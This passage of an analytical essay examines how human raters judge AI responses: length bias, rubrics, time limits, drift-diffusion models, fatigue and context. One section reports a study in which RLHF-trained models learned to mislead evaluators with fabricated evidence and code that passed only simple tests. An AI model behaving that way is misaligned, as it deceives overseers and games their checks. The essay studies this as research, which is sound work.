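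Fleckenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is circular. If professionals give too much credit for length, a long essay they scored 3 is worse than a short one they scored 3, and student teachers who marked the long one down would be correct. The researchers find it implausible that beginners would be less biased than trained raters, and think the professionals' reliance on length is at least partly justified. Students had 30 minutes to write, and developing an argument in that time takes a certain number of words. Their point about length seems reasonable for timed essays, but the appeal to training is weak. Two earlier studies they cite found that scores were slightly more closely related to length among experienced raters than among novices, and training can teach people to overvalue a cue as well as to use it properly.

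Experienced essay raters relied on length more than less experienced ones did, while experienced lawyers apparently relied on it less. Both groups could be making sensible inferences, because length means different things in the two jobs. Professional TOEFL raters see thousands of timed essays in which the better writers usually write more. Senior lawyers may have spent years cutting overlong memos. General raters of AI responses have no comparable training, but they may also have learned to expect more from longer answers. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken conversations with AI models, the measured bias towards longer responses was 12.9% for human judges and 17.3% for AI judges, though the longer responses may also have been more useful.

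This complicates the case for replacing crowdworkers with experts to stop raters from relying on surface cues. Experts bring habits from their own work that may not suit AI responses. A professional essay rater has good reason to treat length as a sign of effort and fluency when a student has half an hour to write. An AI model can easily produce another thousand words, so length is much weaker evidence of the quality of its answer.

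### Splitting the judgment into criteria

Another remedy is to ask narrower questions. If raters substitute because "which response is better?" is too hard, specific criteria should reduce their need to. For the savings pair, a criterion might be whether the calculation gives each deposit only the interest it had time to earn. A rater who has to answer that will look at the faulty step, since the headings can't be used to judge it. A broad criterion such as accuracy would help less, because it doesn't specify what to check. This may be why asking crowdworkers about accuracy separately did not improve their judgments in Wu and Aji's study.

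Legal experts wrote and reviewed specific rubrics for *JudgmentBench*, but scores based on them barely followed the intended order. One reason is that most criteria didn't distinguish between the levels. On criteria that could earn points, outputs at different levels received the same marks in about three-quarters of comparisons. Excellent outputs got more marks than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%, so they won about 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

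A rubric also covers only what its writers thought to include. In a sample of five rubrics, 80% of the items matched one of the six qualities that Claude had varied, but most of those concerned completeness. For example, a response earns the mark for identifying the relevant clause whether the analysis that follows is shrewd or routine. Lawyers comparing whole documents could take the quality of that analysis into account. Deductions for faults explain little of the problem, since removing them raised the share of correctly ordered tasks by at most six or seven percentage points.

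However, much of the apparent advantage of pairwise choice over rubrics could have come from a greater sensitivity to length. Both methods were scored on how well they matched an intended order that was almost the same as the order of length, so favouring longer outputs raised a method's score. The length reversal implies that pairwise choices would have matched the intended order 57% of the time if the outputs had been equally long, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. This comparison is rough, because the 57% comes from 300 pairs that all included an excellent output, and its confidence interval runs from about 51% to 63%. The researchers also did not repeat the length reversal with rubrics, so some of the 54.2% may be due to length too.

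*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the instructions to Claude raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers often differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to detect. It also notes that nobody had validated the rubrics against answers that were already graded. *JudgmentBench* partly addresses the first objection with a further test that mixed the levels of the six qualities. Pairwise choices matched the intended order 58% of the time and rubric scores 45%, a similar gap to before. But GPT-5.4 made those judgments, and lawyers might have judged differently.

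Rubrics are also open to halo effects like the one in Hosking and colleagues' study. Lawyers who like an output overall could be too quick to credit it with making a particular point, especially if checking means searching through several pages.

*JudgmentBench* suggests combining the two methods by using rubrics to inform comparisons instead of to produce scores. A rater could say which response does better on each criterion, and why, before choosing between them. This would draw the rater's attention to the content while still letting them consider merits that the rubric missed. *SoK* cites some support from AI judges: in a study of American law exams, a judge that compared answers when given the rubric did as well as one that scored them separately. But *SoK* describes comparisons with a reason for each criterion as untested. A trial with human raters would need to reverse the length of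 the outputs, as the lawyers' experiment did, because otherwise a method could again look accurate just by favouring the longer answer.

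## Time limits and fast answers

Raters often judge quickly even without a strict limit. The lawyers took a median of less than two minutes per comparison, and in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators took a median of 47 seconds to judge AI responses for helpfulness and 48 seconds for harmlessness. Kahneman holds that time pressure weakens the monitoring that might catch a substitution, which suggests that hurried raters rely more on surface cues.

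### Three minutes to check an argument

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human-style feedback makes an AI model better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used two small, now outdated models, but the design is unusually careful.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. An evaluator saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and the evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the correct verdicts because several people had answered the reading questions without a time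 limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

The researchers then trained the models with rewards that stood in for human judgment. For the reading task, they trained one reward model on people's earlier evaluations of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human evaluations of programs to do the same for the programming task, so they watched how evaluators worked. Evaluators wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, with simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

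| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before training | After | Mistaken judgments overall, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier evaluations | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval of wrong answers rose by up to 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and by 18.3 points on the programming task, while the models' accuracy barely changed. In one case the evaluators did worse than chance, partly because the researchers counted "not sure" as rejecting the model's answer.

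Carelessness doesn't easily explain this. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, but $1 for a wrong one. The researchers had dropped 10 of the 45 readers they hired, particularly those who simply agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model, and nobody saw the same question twice. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Readers used the full three minutes with both models, but this is weaker evidence of equal effort because they couldn't take longer.

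The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. On the reading task, the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently and invented more believable evidence. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of its made-up statistics. On the programming task, one program from the trained model passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

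An evaluator who asked whether an argument cited evidence instead of whether its answer was correct substituted one question for another. But relying on the argument may also have been sensible. Reading a typical passage takes about 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, so evaluators had to search or skim, and they could at least use the argument to decide where to look.

As a control, the researchers also trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and approval of their wrong answers rose much less, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the misleading answers. However, the paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and answer options as the reading model's input, not the passage. If the model never saw the passage, it could hardly learn to answer more accurately, and inventing evidence was one of the few ways left to earn approval. The result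 might then apply less to models that can read their sources. It is unclear whether the passage was missing, because the paper also describes the model as selecting fragments of it.

Because every evaluator on a task had the same time limit, the study shows what mistakes people make in three or ten minutes, but not how many of those mistakes the limit caused. The people whose evaluations trained one of the reading reward models had no time limit, so hurried raters were not needed to produce the misleading model.

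### Experiments that vary the time

To measure the effect of a time limit, researchers have to set different limits for the same task. In 2016, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues did this in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* with crowdworkers who judged whether documents were relevant to a search topic. They concluded that limits improved the judgments and that 25–30 seconds per document was best. Maddalena's doctoral thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in full, and their results are less clear than that conclusion suggests.

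Without a limit, workers in the United States and India spent a median of 13 seconds on each document. The thesis compares their majority verdicts with expert labels, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.50 for the American workers and 0.47 for the Indian workers. In another experiment, new workers judged the same documents but could see each one for at most 15 or 30 seconds. Agreement was 0.49 and 0.50 with the 15-second limit, and 0.47 and 0.48 with the 30-second limit. So the limits made little difference to agreement.

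Agreement was somewhat lower under very short limits. When documents disappeared after three seconds, it was 0.39 among American workers and 0.35 among Indian workers, compared with 0.52 and 0.43 at 15 seconds. Workers always saw the three-second documents last, so practice may have offset some of the effect of the shorter limit.

The largest apparent benefit came from an experiment that showed each document for a fixed time and did not let workers move on early. When that time was 30 seconds, agreement among American workers rose to 0.61. But about three-quarters of workers in the experiment without a limit had spent less than 30 seconds on a document. The fixed time therefore made most people look longer than they would have chosen to, so the improvement may have come from slowing them down.

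Relevance is also easier to judge at a glance than the correctness of an AI response, since a document on the right subject usually contains the right words. Even for relevance judgments, agreement was lower on two technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and ultraviolet damage to the eyes. The thesis suggests that time limits may suit general topics better. The experiments also didn't vary a surface cue, so they can't show whether hurried workers relied more heavily on one.

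No published experiment seems to vary the time limit for raters comparing AI responses. Some recent studies log how long raters take, but people who choose to work quickly may differ from slower people in other ways. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared 60 pairs of stories of about 450 words each. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds per pair, about half the time needed to read both stories at 250 words a minute, while the slowest took 418 seconds. Yet leaving out the fastest annotator changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones.

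People who take longer can even make more mistakes of some kinds. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels suggested by an AI model and corrected those they thought were wrong. They spent about 55 seconds per screen whether the suggestions were right or wrong, and those who took longer overall made more unnecessary corrections. The slower people may have started to see errors that weren't there, or they may have been slow because they were unsure.

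### How haste can strengthen a cue

The drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, describes how people trade speed against accuracy. For a preference pair, it treats the rater as keeping a running total of evidence, which rises when something favours the better response and falls when something favours the worse one. The rater chooses the better response if the total reaches +a first and the worse one if it reaches −a first.

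The drift, v, is the average rate at which the total moves towards the better response, and random noise makes the total wander. Drift is high when the content gap is large and easy to see, and low when the responses are nearly tied or an error is well hidden. The boundary, a, represents caution. A rater in a hurry sets it lower and decides on less evidence.

A cue such as length is visible before the rater has read anything, so it may act as a head start. The total then begins at z instead of 0, and z is negative if the cue favours the worse response. Let P(x) be the probability that a total now at x will reach +a before −a. Over a very short time, the total changes by v on average per unit of time, and with unit noise its variance grows at a rate of 1. P(x) must equal the average of P over the places the total might move to, which gives

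½P″(x) + vP′(x) = 0

The solutions are a constant plus a multiple of e^(−2vx). Since P must be 0 at −a and 1 at +a, the probability of choosing the better response from a starting point of z is

P = (1 − e^(−2v(z + a))) / (1 − e^(−4va))

With no head start, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score difference of 2av.

Suppose v is 0.1 and z is −0.3. If a is 1, the rater chooses the worse response about 60% of the time, and if a is 0.5, 78% of the time. The head start is the same size in both cases, but it matters more when the boundaries are close. When a is 1, the total starts 0.7 from the wrong choice and 1.3 from the right one. When a is 0.5, those distances are 0.2 and 0.8, and little evidence can accumulate before the rater decides.

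Time pressure can strengthen a cue's effect on choices without changing the cue's pull. The effect more than doubles in log-odds, from 0.62 to 1.39. This complicates using cue weights to test for substitution, because raters who hurry more on hard pairs would give length a higher weight there even if they never substituted an easier question. Researchers need to make sure that raters are equally cautious on easy and hard pairs, or measure how cautious they are.

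A cue might instead work throughout the reading. A confident tone could make each claim seem a little more convincing, as a trusted source did for the careful readers in the answering-machine experiment. The cue then changes the drift, and hurrying has the opposite effect. If content contributes 0.1 to the drift and the cue contributes −0.3, the net drift is −0.2. Lowering the boundary from 1 to 0.5 then cuts the error rate from 60% to 55%, because the rater has less time to be misled and the choice depends more on noise.

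The table compares these cases with a rater who ignores the content and judges only which response is longer. This rater's drift is set to −1.5 for illustration, on the assumption that length is easy to judge. Times are in the model's own units, not seconds. The average time is (a(2P − 1) − z)/v, because the total moves from z to one of the boundaries at an average rate of v.

| What the cue does on a hard pair | Errors, a = 1 | Errors, a = 0.5 | Average time, a = 1 |
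|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45% | 48% | 1.00 |
| Gives a head start | 60% | 78% | 0.93 |
| Changes the drift during reading | 60% | 55% | 0.99 |
| Replaces the content | 95% | 82% | 0.60 |

A tighter time limit doesn't clearly separate substitution from the alternatives. A rater who already judges only by length makes fewer length-driven errors under time pressure, because they sometimes misjudge which response is longer. But the pressure could also cause other raters to begin substituting, which would increase these errors. An increase is equally consistent with raters trying to judge quality but running out of time after noticing length first.

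The drift-diffusion model also assumes that evidence arrives steadily, which isn't always true. On the savings pair, a rater might learn almost nothing about which figure is right until they finish the sum in a spreadsheet, and then learn everything at once. A time limit that expires just before then could do far more harm than the formula predicts.

### Quick answers to hard questions

The average times suggest a better test. With no cue and a boundary of 1, a clear pair with a drift of 1.5 takes 0.60 units on average, and the hard pair takes 1.00. The ordinary drift-diffusion model predicts slow choices on near ties because the evidence favors neither response. A head start makes choices that follow the cue faster than choices that go against it, but the hard pair still takes 0.93 on average.

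Substitution lets raters answer near ties quickly, because they can easily see which response is longer. Quick choices on near ties would therefore count against the ordinary model if they consistently followed a cue such as length. Careless clicking is also quick, but it doesn't consistently favour the longer response.

Raters making sensible inferences could show the same pattern, since a rater who can't judge the savings calculation has little reason to keep reading. Researchers would still have to tell raters that length doesn't indicate quality and see whether they still choose quickly.

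When the lawyers chose quickly, they showed no special preference for the longer output, but the researchers did not set out to test this. Total time is also a poor measure of decision time for AI responses, because raters may spend most of it reading, and longer responses take longer to read. A proper test would measure how long raters take to decide after reading both responses, or at least compare pairs of similar length.

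### When speed counts as strength

Some researchers want to use response times to improve reward models. An ordinary preference label records which response a rater chose, but not how much better they thought it was. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) propose treating quick choices as strong preferences. Some people are slower than others and some tasks take longer, so they compare times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same rater.

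The method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to put a larger score difference between the two responses in the faster comparisons. Let s₁ be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one in the faster of two comparisons, and s₂ the same difference in the slower one. The probability of the observed order is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

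The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a difference of 0, which always comes last. This pushes the reward model to score every chosen response above the rejected one. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

If the reward model assigns a reward difference of 1.7 to the faster comparison and 0.5 to the slower one, the observed order has a probability of 0.42. Swapping the two differences lowers the probability to 0.17, so training favours giving the faster choice the larger difference.

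On synthetic data, this method matched standard Bradley-Terry training with 61–83% of the comparisons. However, Kaufmann and colleagues generated the response times using formulas in which stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices. Their test with language models measured preference strength by agreement between annotators instead of response times. The results therefore show that the method can use speed if speed reflects strength, but not that speed reflects strength when people compare AI responses.

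*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to solve a different problem, which is that when raters differ, the response chosen most often may not be the one with the stronger average preference. Suppose that 70% of raters mildly prefer response A, with a drift of 0.5 towards it, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of 2 towards it. With a boundary of 1, A wins about 52% of the choices, although the average drift is 0.25 towards B. The raters who prefer B will tend to choose faster, so response times can help show that their preference is stronger.

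Echenique and colleagues assume that every rater follows the drift-diffusion model, starts at 0 and has the same boundary, but that drifts may differ. They estimate the boundary from the response times, then count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on its speed. With a boundary of 1, the weight is about 4.0 for a choice made after 0.2 units of time, 1.0 after 0.5 units and 0.16 after 1 unit. They prove that, under their assumptions, the average of these weighted choices converges to the true average preference.

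They tested the method on simulated choices and on 13,793 real choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum later. For the real choices, they compared the estimated preferences with an average of the 98 participants' individual preferences. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without them. Response times improved the estimates, but choosing between sums of money requires much less reading than comparing AI responses and involves nothing hidden to check.

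Fast heuristic answers would distort the results of both methods. Suppose ten raters judge the savings pair. Six see the headings and choose the long, wrong answer after 0.2 units, while four work through the sum and choose the short answer after 1 unit. The choices alone imply an average drift of about 0.2 towards the wrong answer. Weighting them by speed raises that to about 2.3. Each quick choice then counts roughly 25 times as much as a slow one, so the raters who worked through the sum have almost no influence.

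If the six raters substituted length for quality, the estimate might accurately measure how strongly they preferred the longer response, but it would be a mistake to treat that as a strong preference for better content. If length only made them lean toward the longer response at the start, the method's assumption that everyone starts at 0 would be wrong. Comparing times within the same rater, as *ResponseRank* can, corrects for differences between slow and fast workers, but not for one person checking some pairs and only glancing at the length of others.

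Another problem is that caution may vary between raters or over time. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge this and show that their estimate of the boundary then converges on the boundary of the least cautious raters. Caution could vary over time if, for example, tiredness during a long session made people settle for less evidence.

Instructions can also produce quick choices that don't reflect a strong preference. *JudgmentBench* told lawyers to pick a winner even if the choice felt like a coin toss. A rater who quickly sees that two responses are equally good may pick one at once, and a method that infers strength of preference from speed would record a strong preference. Allowing ties would remove some of these choices, but raters who are sure for the wrong reason would still choose quickly.

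Developers could ask raters how strong their preferences are instead of inferring it from speed. Repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give some support for this. Participants preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it "much better", and 58.6% if they had called it "slightly better". But raters can also strongly prefer a response that is convincing and wrong. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, training the reading model led evaluators to approve more of its wrong arguments with 100% confidence.

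A developer who wants to use raters' response times could first test them on pairs with known answers, including some where the longer response is worse. If quick choices are more accurate than slow ones on those pairs too, giving them more weight is reasonable. If quick choices mostly favour the longer response, giving them more weight would train the reward model to prefer length.

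## Long annotation sessions and fatigue

Tired raters may make more random errors, choosing the worse response more often regardless of its surface features. They may start repeating the same choice, for example clicking the left-hand response many times in a row. Or they may stop checking the content and judge by length or tone instead. Only this last change would be evidence of attribute substitution.

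The table shows how each change would affect a rater judging the clear pair from the earlier example, where the content gap is 3. The fresh rater gives content a weight of 1 and length a weight of 0.5. Random error halves both weights. The repetitive rater clicks on the same side as last time on 30% of pairs, whatever the responses contain. The rater who relies more on length halves the weight on content and doubles the weight on length. All the numbers are illustrative.

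| Rater | Errors when the longer response is worse | Errors when the longer response is better |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Tired, more random | 22% | 15% |
| Tired, more repetitive | 20% | 17% |
| Tired, more reliant on length | 38% | 7.6% |

Errors rise in every case, so falling accuracy alone can't show that raters are substituting. The difference between the columns is more useful because, in log-odds, it doubles for the rater who relies more on length and shrinks for the other two tired raters.

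### Longer runs and lower agreement

The most detailed recent record of annotators changing over time involves tweets rather than preference pairs. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, they labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May. The software recorded the time of every label.

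One measure was run length, the number of identical labels in a row. For example, the sequence neutral, neutral, negative has runs of two and one, so its mean run length is 1.5. The students' mean run length rose from 1.4–1.5 in the practice batch to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was most consistent for two students, and the researchers suspect that these two had begun labelling automatically.

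The other measure was agreement, calculated as

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

P is the proportion of matching labels across all pairs of students, and k is the number of possible labels. As before, κ is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The students' κ fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five labels, pairs of students agreed on average on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end.

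Autopilot would explain both results, but so would a change in the tweets or in how the students used the labels. Even an attentive annotator produces runs of the same label by chance. If the labels come in random order and p is each label's share of the total, two neighbouring tweets have the same label with probability Σp², and the expected mean run length is 1/(1 − Σp²). The final dataset was about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives a mean run of 1.62 tweets. If a student began calling 60% of tweets neutral, 30% negative and 10% positive, the mean would be 1.85 without any autopilot. The practice batch is also too small to give a precise baseline.

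Longer gaps between the students' labels could also explain the fall in agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, κ was 0.98. When the gap between the first and last label was more than a day, it was 0.65. The average gap was under a day in the first two batches and over 20 days in the seventh. The researchers suggest that students working at the same time shared a similar state of mind. The students had no access to one another's labels, but near-perfect agreement on such a subjective task could mean that they were sitting together and talking. If so, agreement might have fallen because they stopped conferring.

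The sharpest drop in agreement, from 0.82 to 0.64, came in the fifth batch, around a period of tests and deadlines, and the last batch overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester. The students may have been tired, but not necessarily from labelling tweets. By the sixth batch they took a median of less than nine seconds per tweet, and at nine seconds each, a batch of 500 takes about 75 minutes. Most of their gain in speed came between the first two batches, when agreement held steady.

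The kind of disagreement could help distinguish carelessness from a change in standards. Random clicking would spread disagreements across all the labels, while different ideas of what counts as neutral would concentrate them on a few. Most disagreements were between negative and neutral, but the paper contradicts itself about whether this confusion changed. The results section describes it as growing in later batches, while the discussion calls it stable and attributes the decline to disagreements across all the labels. Neither account would show substitution, because the study did not test whether the students came to rely more on any surface cue.

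### Workers who stayed accurate for months

Much larger datasets show little decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed millions of annotations by Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other workers' answers. They focused on workers who had completed at least 100 tasks, which took five hours or more. Accuracy went from 97.9% to 96.6% for descriptions, 88.4% to 87.5% for questions and answers, and 88.1% to 89.0% for checking. Checkers' time per item also fell by about 25%, from 4.5 seconds to under 3.4.

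About 7% of workers describing images eventually submitted much the same phrases for almost every image, and about 2% did something similar with questions. Their answers were still factually correct, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the repetition.

The researchers also tested whether workers do only as much as they must. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to do the checking task with a required accuracy of either 96% or 70% on items with known answers. Workers averaged 93–95% under both standards. But among workers who needed 96% and could see their score, 200 out of 267 stopped after falling below 96%.

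The study is limited as evidence about raters who have to finish a shift, because its workers could take a break or leave when they got tired. Those who stayed may have been unusually resistant to fatigue. The analysis also followed accuracy from each worker's first task to their last, often over weeks or months, so it could miss a decline in the final hour of every session if workers recovered overnight. The tasks were also easy, which left little reason to use a shortcut. In one example, workers had to decide whether "the zebras have stripes" correctly described part of a picture.

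People speed up early in a session as they learn the task, which can look like fatigue. *How do annotators label short texts?* (Räbiger, Spiliopoulou and Saygın, 2018) found that annotators took less time per tweet as they went on, and attributed this to learning what positive and negative tweets look like. A follow-up by the same researchers, *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018), estimated that this early phase lasted about 25 tweets.

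The follow-up compared labels on easy and difficult tweets by training simple prediction programs on each, on the assumption that more reliable labels would produce better predictions. With labels from the first 25 tweets, the programs trained on easy tweets did better in 13 of 54 comparisons. With labels from the next 25, they did better in 36. The comparisons reused the labels of 44 students, so they provide much less evidence than 54 separate experiments would. Still, researchers who treat a rater's first few judgments as the rested baseline could mistake the end of learning for the start of fatigue. Räbiger and colleagues discarded everything after the fiftieth tweet to avoid effects of fatigue.

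### What a convincing test needs

To tell whether repeated labels are lazy, researchers have to know the correct labels. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) used existing data from crowdworkers to predict each answer from the worker's previous one, controlling for the correct answer. If workers judge each item on its merits, the previous answer should make no difference. Controlling for the correct answer also keeps a run of neutral tweets from being counted as a run of lazy labels, as it could be if researchers looked only at run lengths.

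Workers alternated too much between answers on two tasks that had only two possible answers. One asked whether a sentence followed from another, and the other asked which of two events came first. After the researchers excluded people who gave the same answer throughout, workers who had just given an answer had lower odds of giving it again than workers who had just given the other one. The odds were 17% lower on the first task and 40% lower on the second. Workers may have felt that a string of identical answers couldn't be right. Mathur and colleagues cite a 2016 study that found the same tendency among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, so experience doesn't necessarily prevent it.

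On a third task, workers scored 100 translations in a row, and their scores moved slightly towards the one they had just given. Among the most reliable workers, a difference of one standard deviation in the previous score moved the next score by 0.044 standard deviations in the first third of the translations and by 0.015 in the last third. Fatigue would have made the effect grow over the session. The researchers think these workers were still learning to use the scale at the start. Among workers whose scores were poor enough to be rejected, the effect was much larger and did not fade.

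A serious flaw in the translation data was that everyone who scored a given set saw it in the same order. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12, because the order had biased them all in the same direction. The researchers also used an average of workers' scores as the correct score, so it contained part of the bias. They recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the effects of order largely cancel out when their scores are averaged.

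Even when items appear in random order, a rater's standards can shift with what they have just seen. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that a text seemed less subjective after several highly subjective ones in a row. Similarly, a rater might find a moderately long response short after a series of very long ones. This would change how they judge length as a cue, but not how much weight they give it.

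Researchers can easily check for drift by repeating some items without telling the annotators. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of phrasing in research papers, two annotators marked the examples they found annoying, and each unknowingly judged 80 of them twice. They gave the same label both times for 61 and 67 examples respectively, and neither showed a clear drift towards or away from "annoying". One annotator used that label more in the second batch, which came on a different day, but the rate was flat within each batch. Day-to-day changes can therefore look like fatigue if researchers only compare early and late work.

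### Strain shared by many raters

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that people who work for long periods under strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. The paper has no data on raters and acknowledges that little is known about people who compare AI responses. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who see violent and abusive material.

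Its mathematical argument explains why more ratings might not help. Let p₀ be the probability that an unstressed rater prefers the more comforting response, f the share of ratings made under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that probability. The overall probability is

p = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

If the rate without strain (p₀) is 50%, a fifth of ratings are made under strain, and strain adds 15 percentage points, the overall rate is 53%. Collecting more ratings under the same conditions makes the estimate of 53% more precise but doesn't bring it back to 50%. The shift would cancel out only if strain pushed different raters in opposite directions.

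Raters who share an employer or a schedule may also make similar errors, which makes the shift harder to detect. For groups of n raters whose judgments have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of raters is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The margin of error on a 50% figure then grows from about 3 percentage points to about 14. The correlation could easily hide the 3-point shift, though it does not cause or enlarge it.

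The proposed audit has two parts. A pilot would measure how comforting the responses of three publicly available AI models are, but it can't show whether strained raters caused any difference. The second part would directly test whether raters choose validating responses more often as their exposure to distressing material accumulates, which requires private records from AI companies or their contractors. Even a clear increase would not necessarily be substitution, because strained raters might have come to value comfort more, or they might be using the comfort they feel as a stand-in for quality.

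### Measuring a cue's weight across a session

No published study seems to measure how much weight raters give to a surface cue at different points in a session of comparing AI responses, but *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* tracked how long annotators took on each successive pair of stories to check for fatigue. Its fastest annotator kept a steady pace, which the researchers took as a sign that this person wasn't rushing. However, the Setswana annotators' agreement dropped most sharply after their pace had levelled off, so a steady pace doesn't guarantee consistent judgment.

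A direct test would use pairs in which someone has already established which response is better, with length varied separately from quality. Each rater would see the pairs in their own random order, with the longer and better responses randomly placed on the left or right. The analysis could then use the model

log-odds of choosing left = c + (w_c + d_c t)G + (w_s + d_s t)L + (h + kt)R

Here t is the position in the session, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. G is how much better the left response is, L is +1 if it is longer and −1 if it is shorter, and R is +1 if the rater chose left last time and −1 if they chose right. The constant c is the rater's general preference for one side. The w terms are the starting weights of content and length, and the d terms are how much those weights change by the end. The term h is the starting tendency to repeat a side, and k is how much that tendency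 changes.

If fatigue only makes raters more random, both d_c and d_s will be negative. If it makes them repetitive, k will be positive. If they come to rely more on length, d_s will be positive. Random error lowers both weights, so it could hide some of the increased reliance on length. A d_s near zero would therefore not rule out substitution if d_c were strongly negative.

The test needs roughly 5,000 choices for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.2 in the weight of length between the first and second halves of a session, assuming raters choose correctly about 80% of the time. That is about 50 raters judging 100 pairs each. All raters should do some practice pairs first, and researchers should fix the number of pairs in advance so that the most tired raters don't drop out before the end.

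An increase would still have more than one explanation. Tired raters might settle for less evidence, which can strengthen a cue's effect on choices in the same way as a time limit. They might also notice that they are reading less carefully and sensibly rely more on length, so researchers would need to tell them that length is uninformative. Giving a random half of the raters a break midway would help separate fatigue from habit. If the weight of length fell after the break, fatigue would be the likely cause, because a habit learned during the session would probably persist.

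Developers may already have data for a rough version of this analysis. Kaufmann and colleagues worked with preference data that identified each annotator and included response times and text lengths. If such a dataset also records the order of each person's choices, researchers could check whether the longer response wins more often late in a session. The result would be less conclusive than one from an experiment, because longer responses in ordinary data are often better, and pairs seen late in a session may differ from those seen early.

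## Added context and swapped choices: what raters' stated reasons show

Researchers can test attribute substitution by making careful judgment easier, as well as by making it harder with time limits or long sessions. If raters use length or tone because they can't tell which response is better, giving them the information they lack should make them rely less on those cues.

### Telling raters what the user needs

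Many requests to chatbots leave out information that the answer depends on. Whether coffee is good for you, for example, depends partly on your blood pressure. A rater who doesn't know who is asking has little basis for choosing between two sensible answers, and may pick the one that looks better. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, examined how raters judge answers when they have this information.

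Researchers took 3,580 requests from five collections that developers use to test language models. An AI model classified 76% as open-ended, 19% as asking for an opinion and 18% as leaving out essential information, with some requests in more than one category. Three AI models all classified 1,881 of the requests as needing context. This context consisted of follow-up questions with answers, such as "Do you have hypertension?" and "Yes", averaging about nine per request.

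Crowdworkers then compared responses from three pairs of AI models, all since superseded, under three conditions. In the first, neither the models nor the crowdworkers had the context. In the second, only the crowdworkers had it. In the third, both did. Each condition covered 100 requests for each pair of models, and three crowdworkers judged each request, giving 2,700 ratings. The crowdworkers could declare a tie and had to write a reason for their verdict.

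The second condition is the most useful for testing the attribute substitution account, because it changes what raters know but not how the models wrote their responses. In Kahneman's terms, the added context makes the target attribute more accessible, so raters should substitute other attributes for it less than in the first condition.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of ratings that matched the most common verdict on each request. Three matching verdicts count as 100%, two as 67%, and three different ones as 33%. Three people choosing at random between A, B and a tie would average 63%, so scores in the seventies are closer to chance than they may seem. The table combines the three pairs of models. Its counts are out of 300 requests and are calculated from the published percentages.

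| Who had the context | Average agreement | All three agreed | Two agreed | All three differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 69.3% | 77 | 170 | 53 |
| Crowdworkers only | 73.4% | 93 | 175 | 32 |
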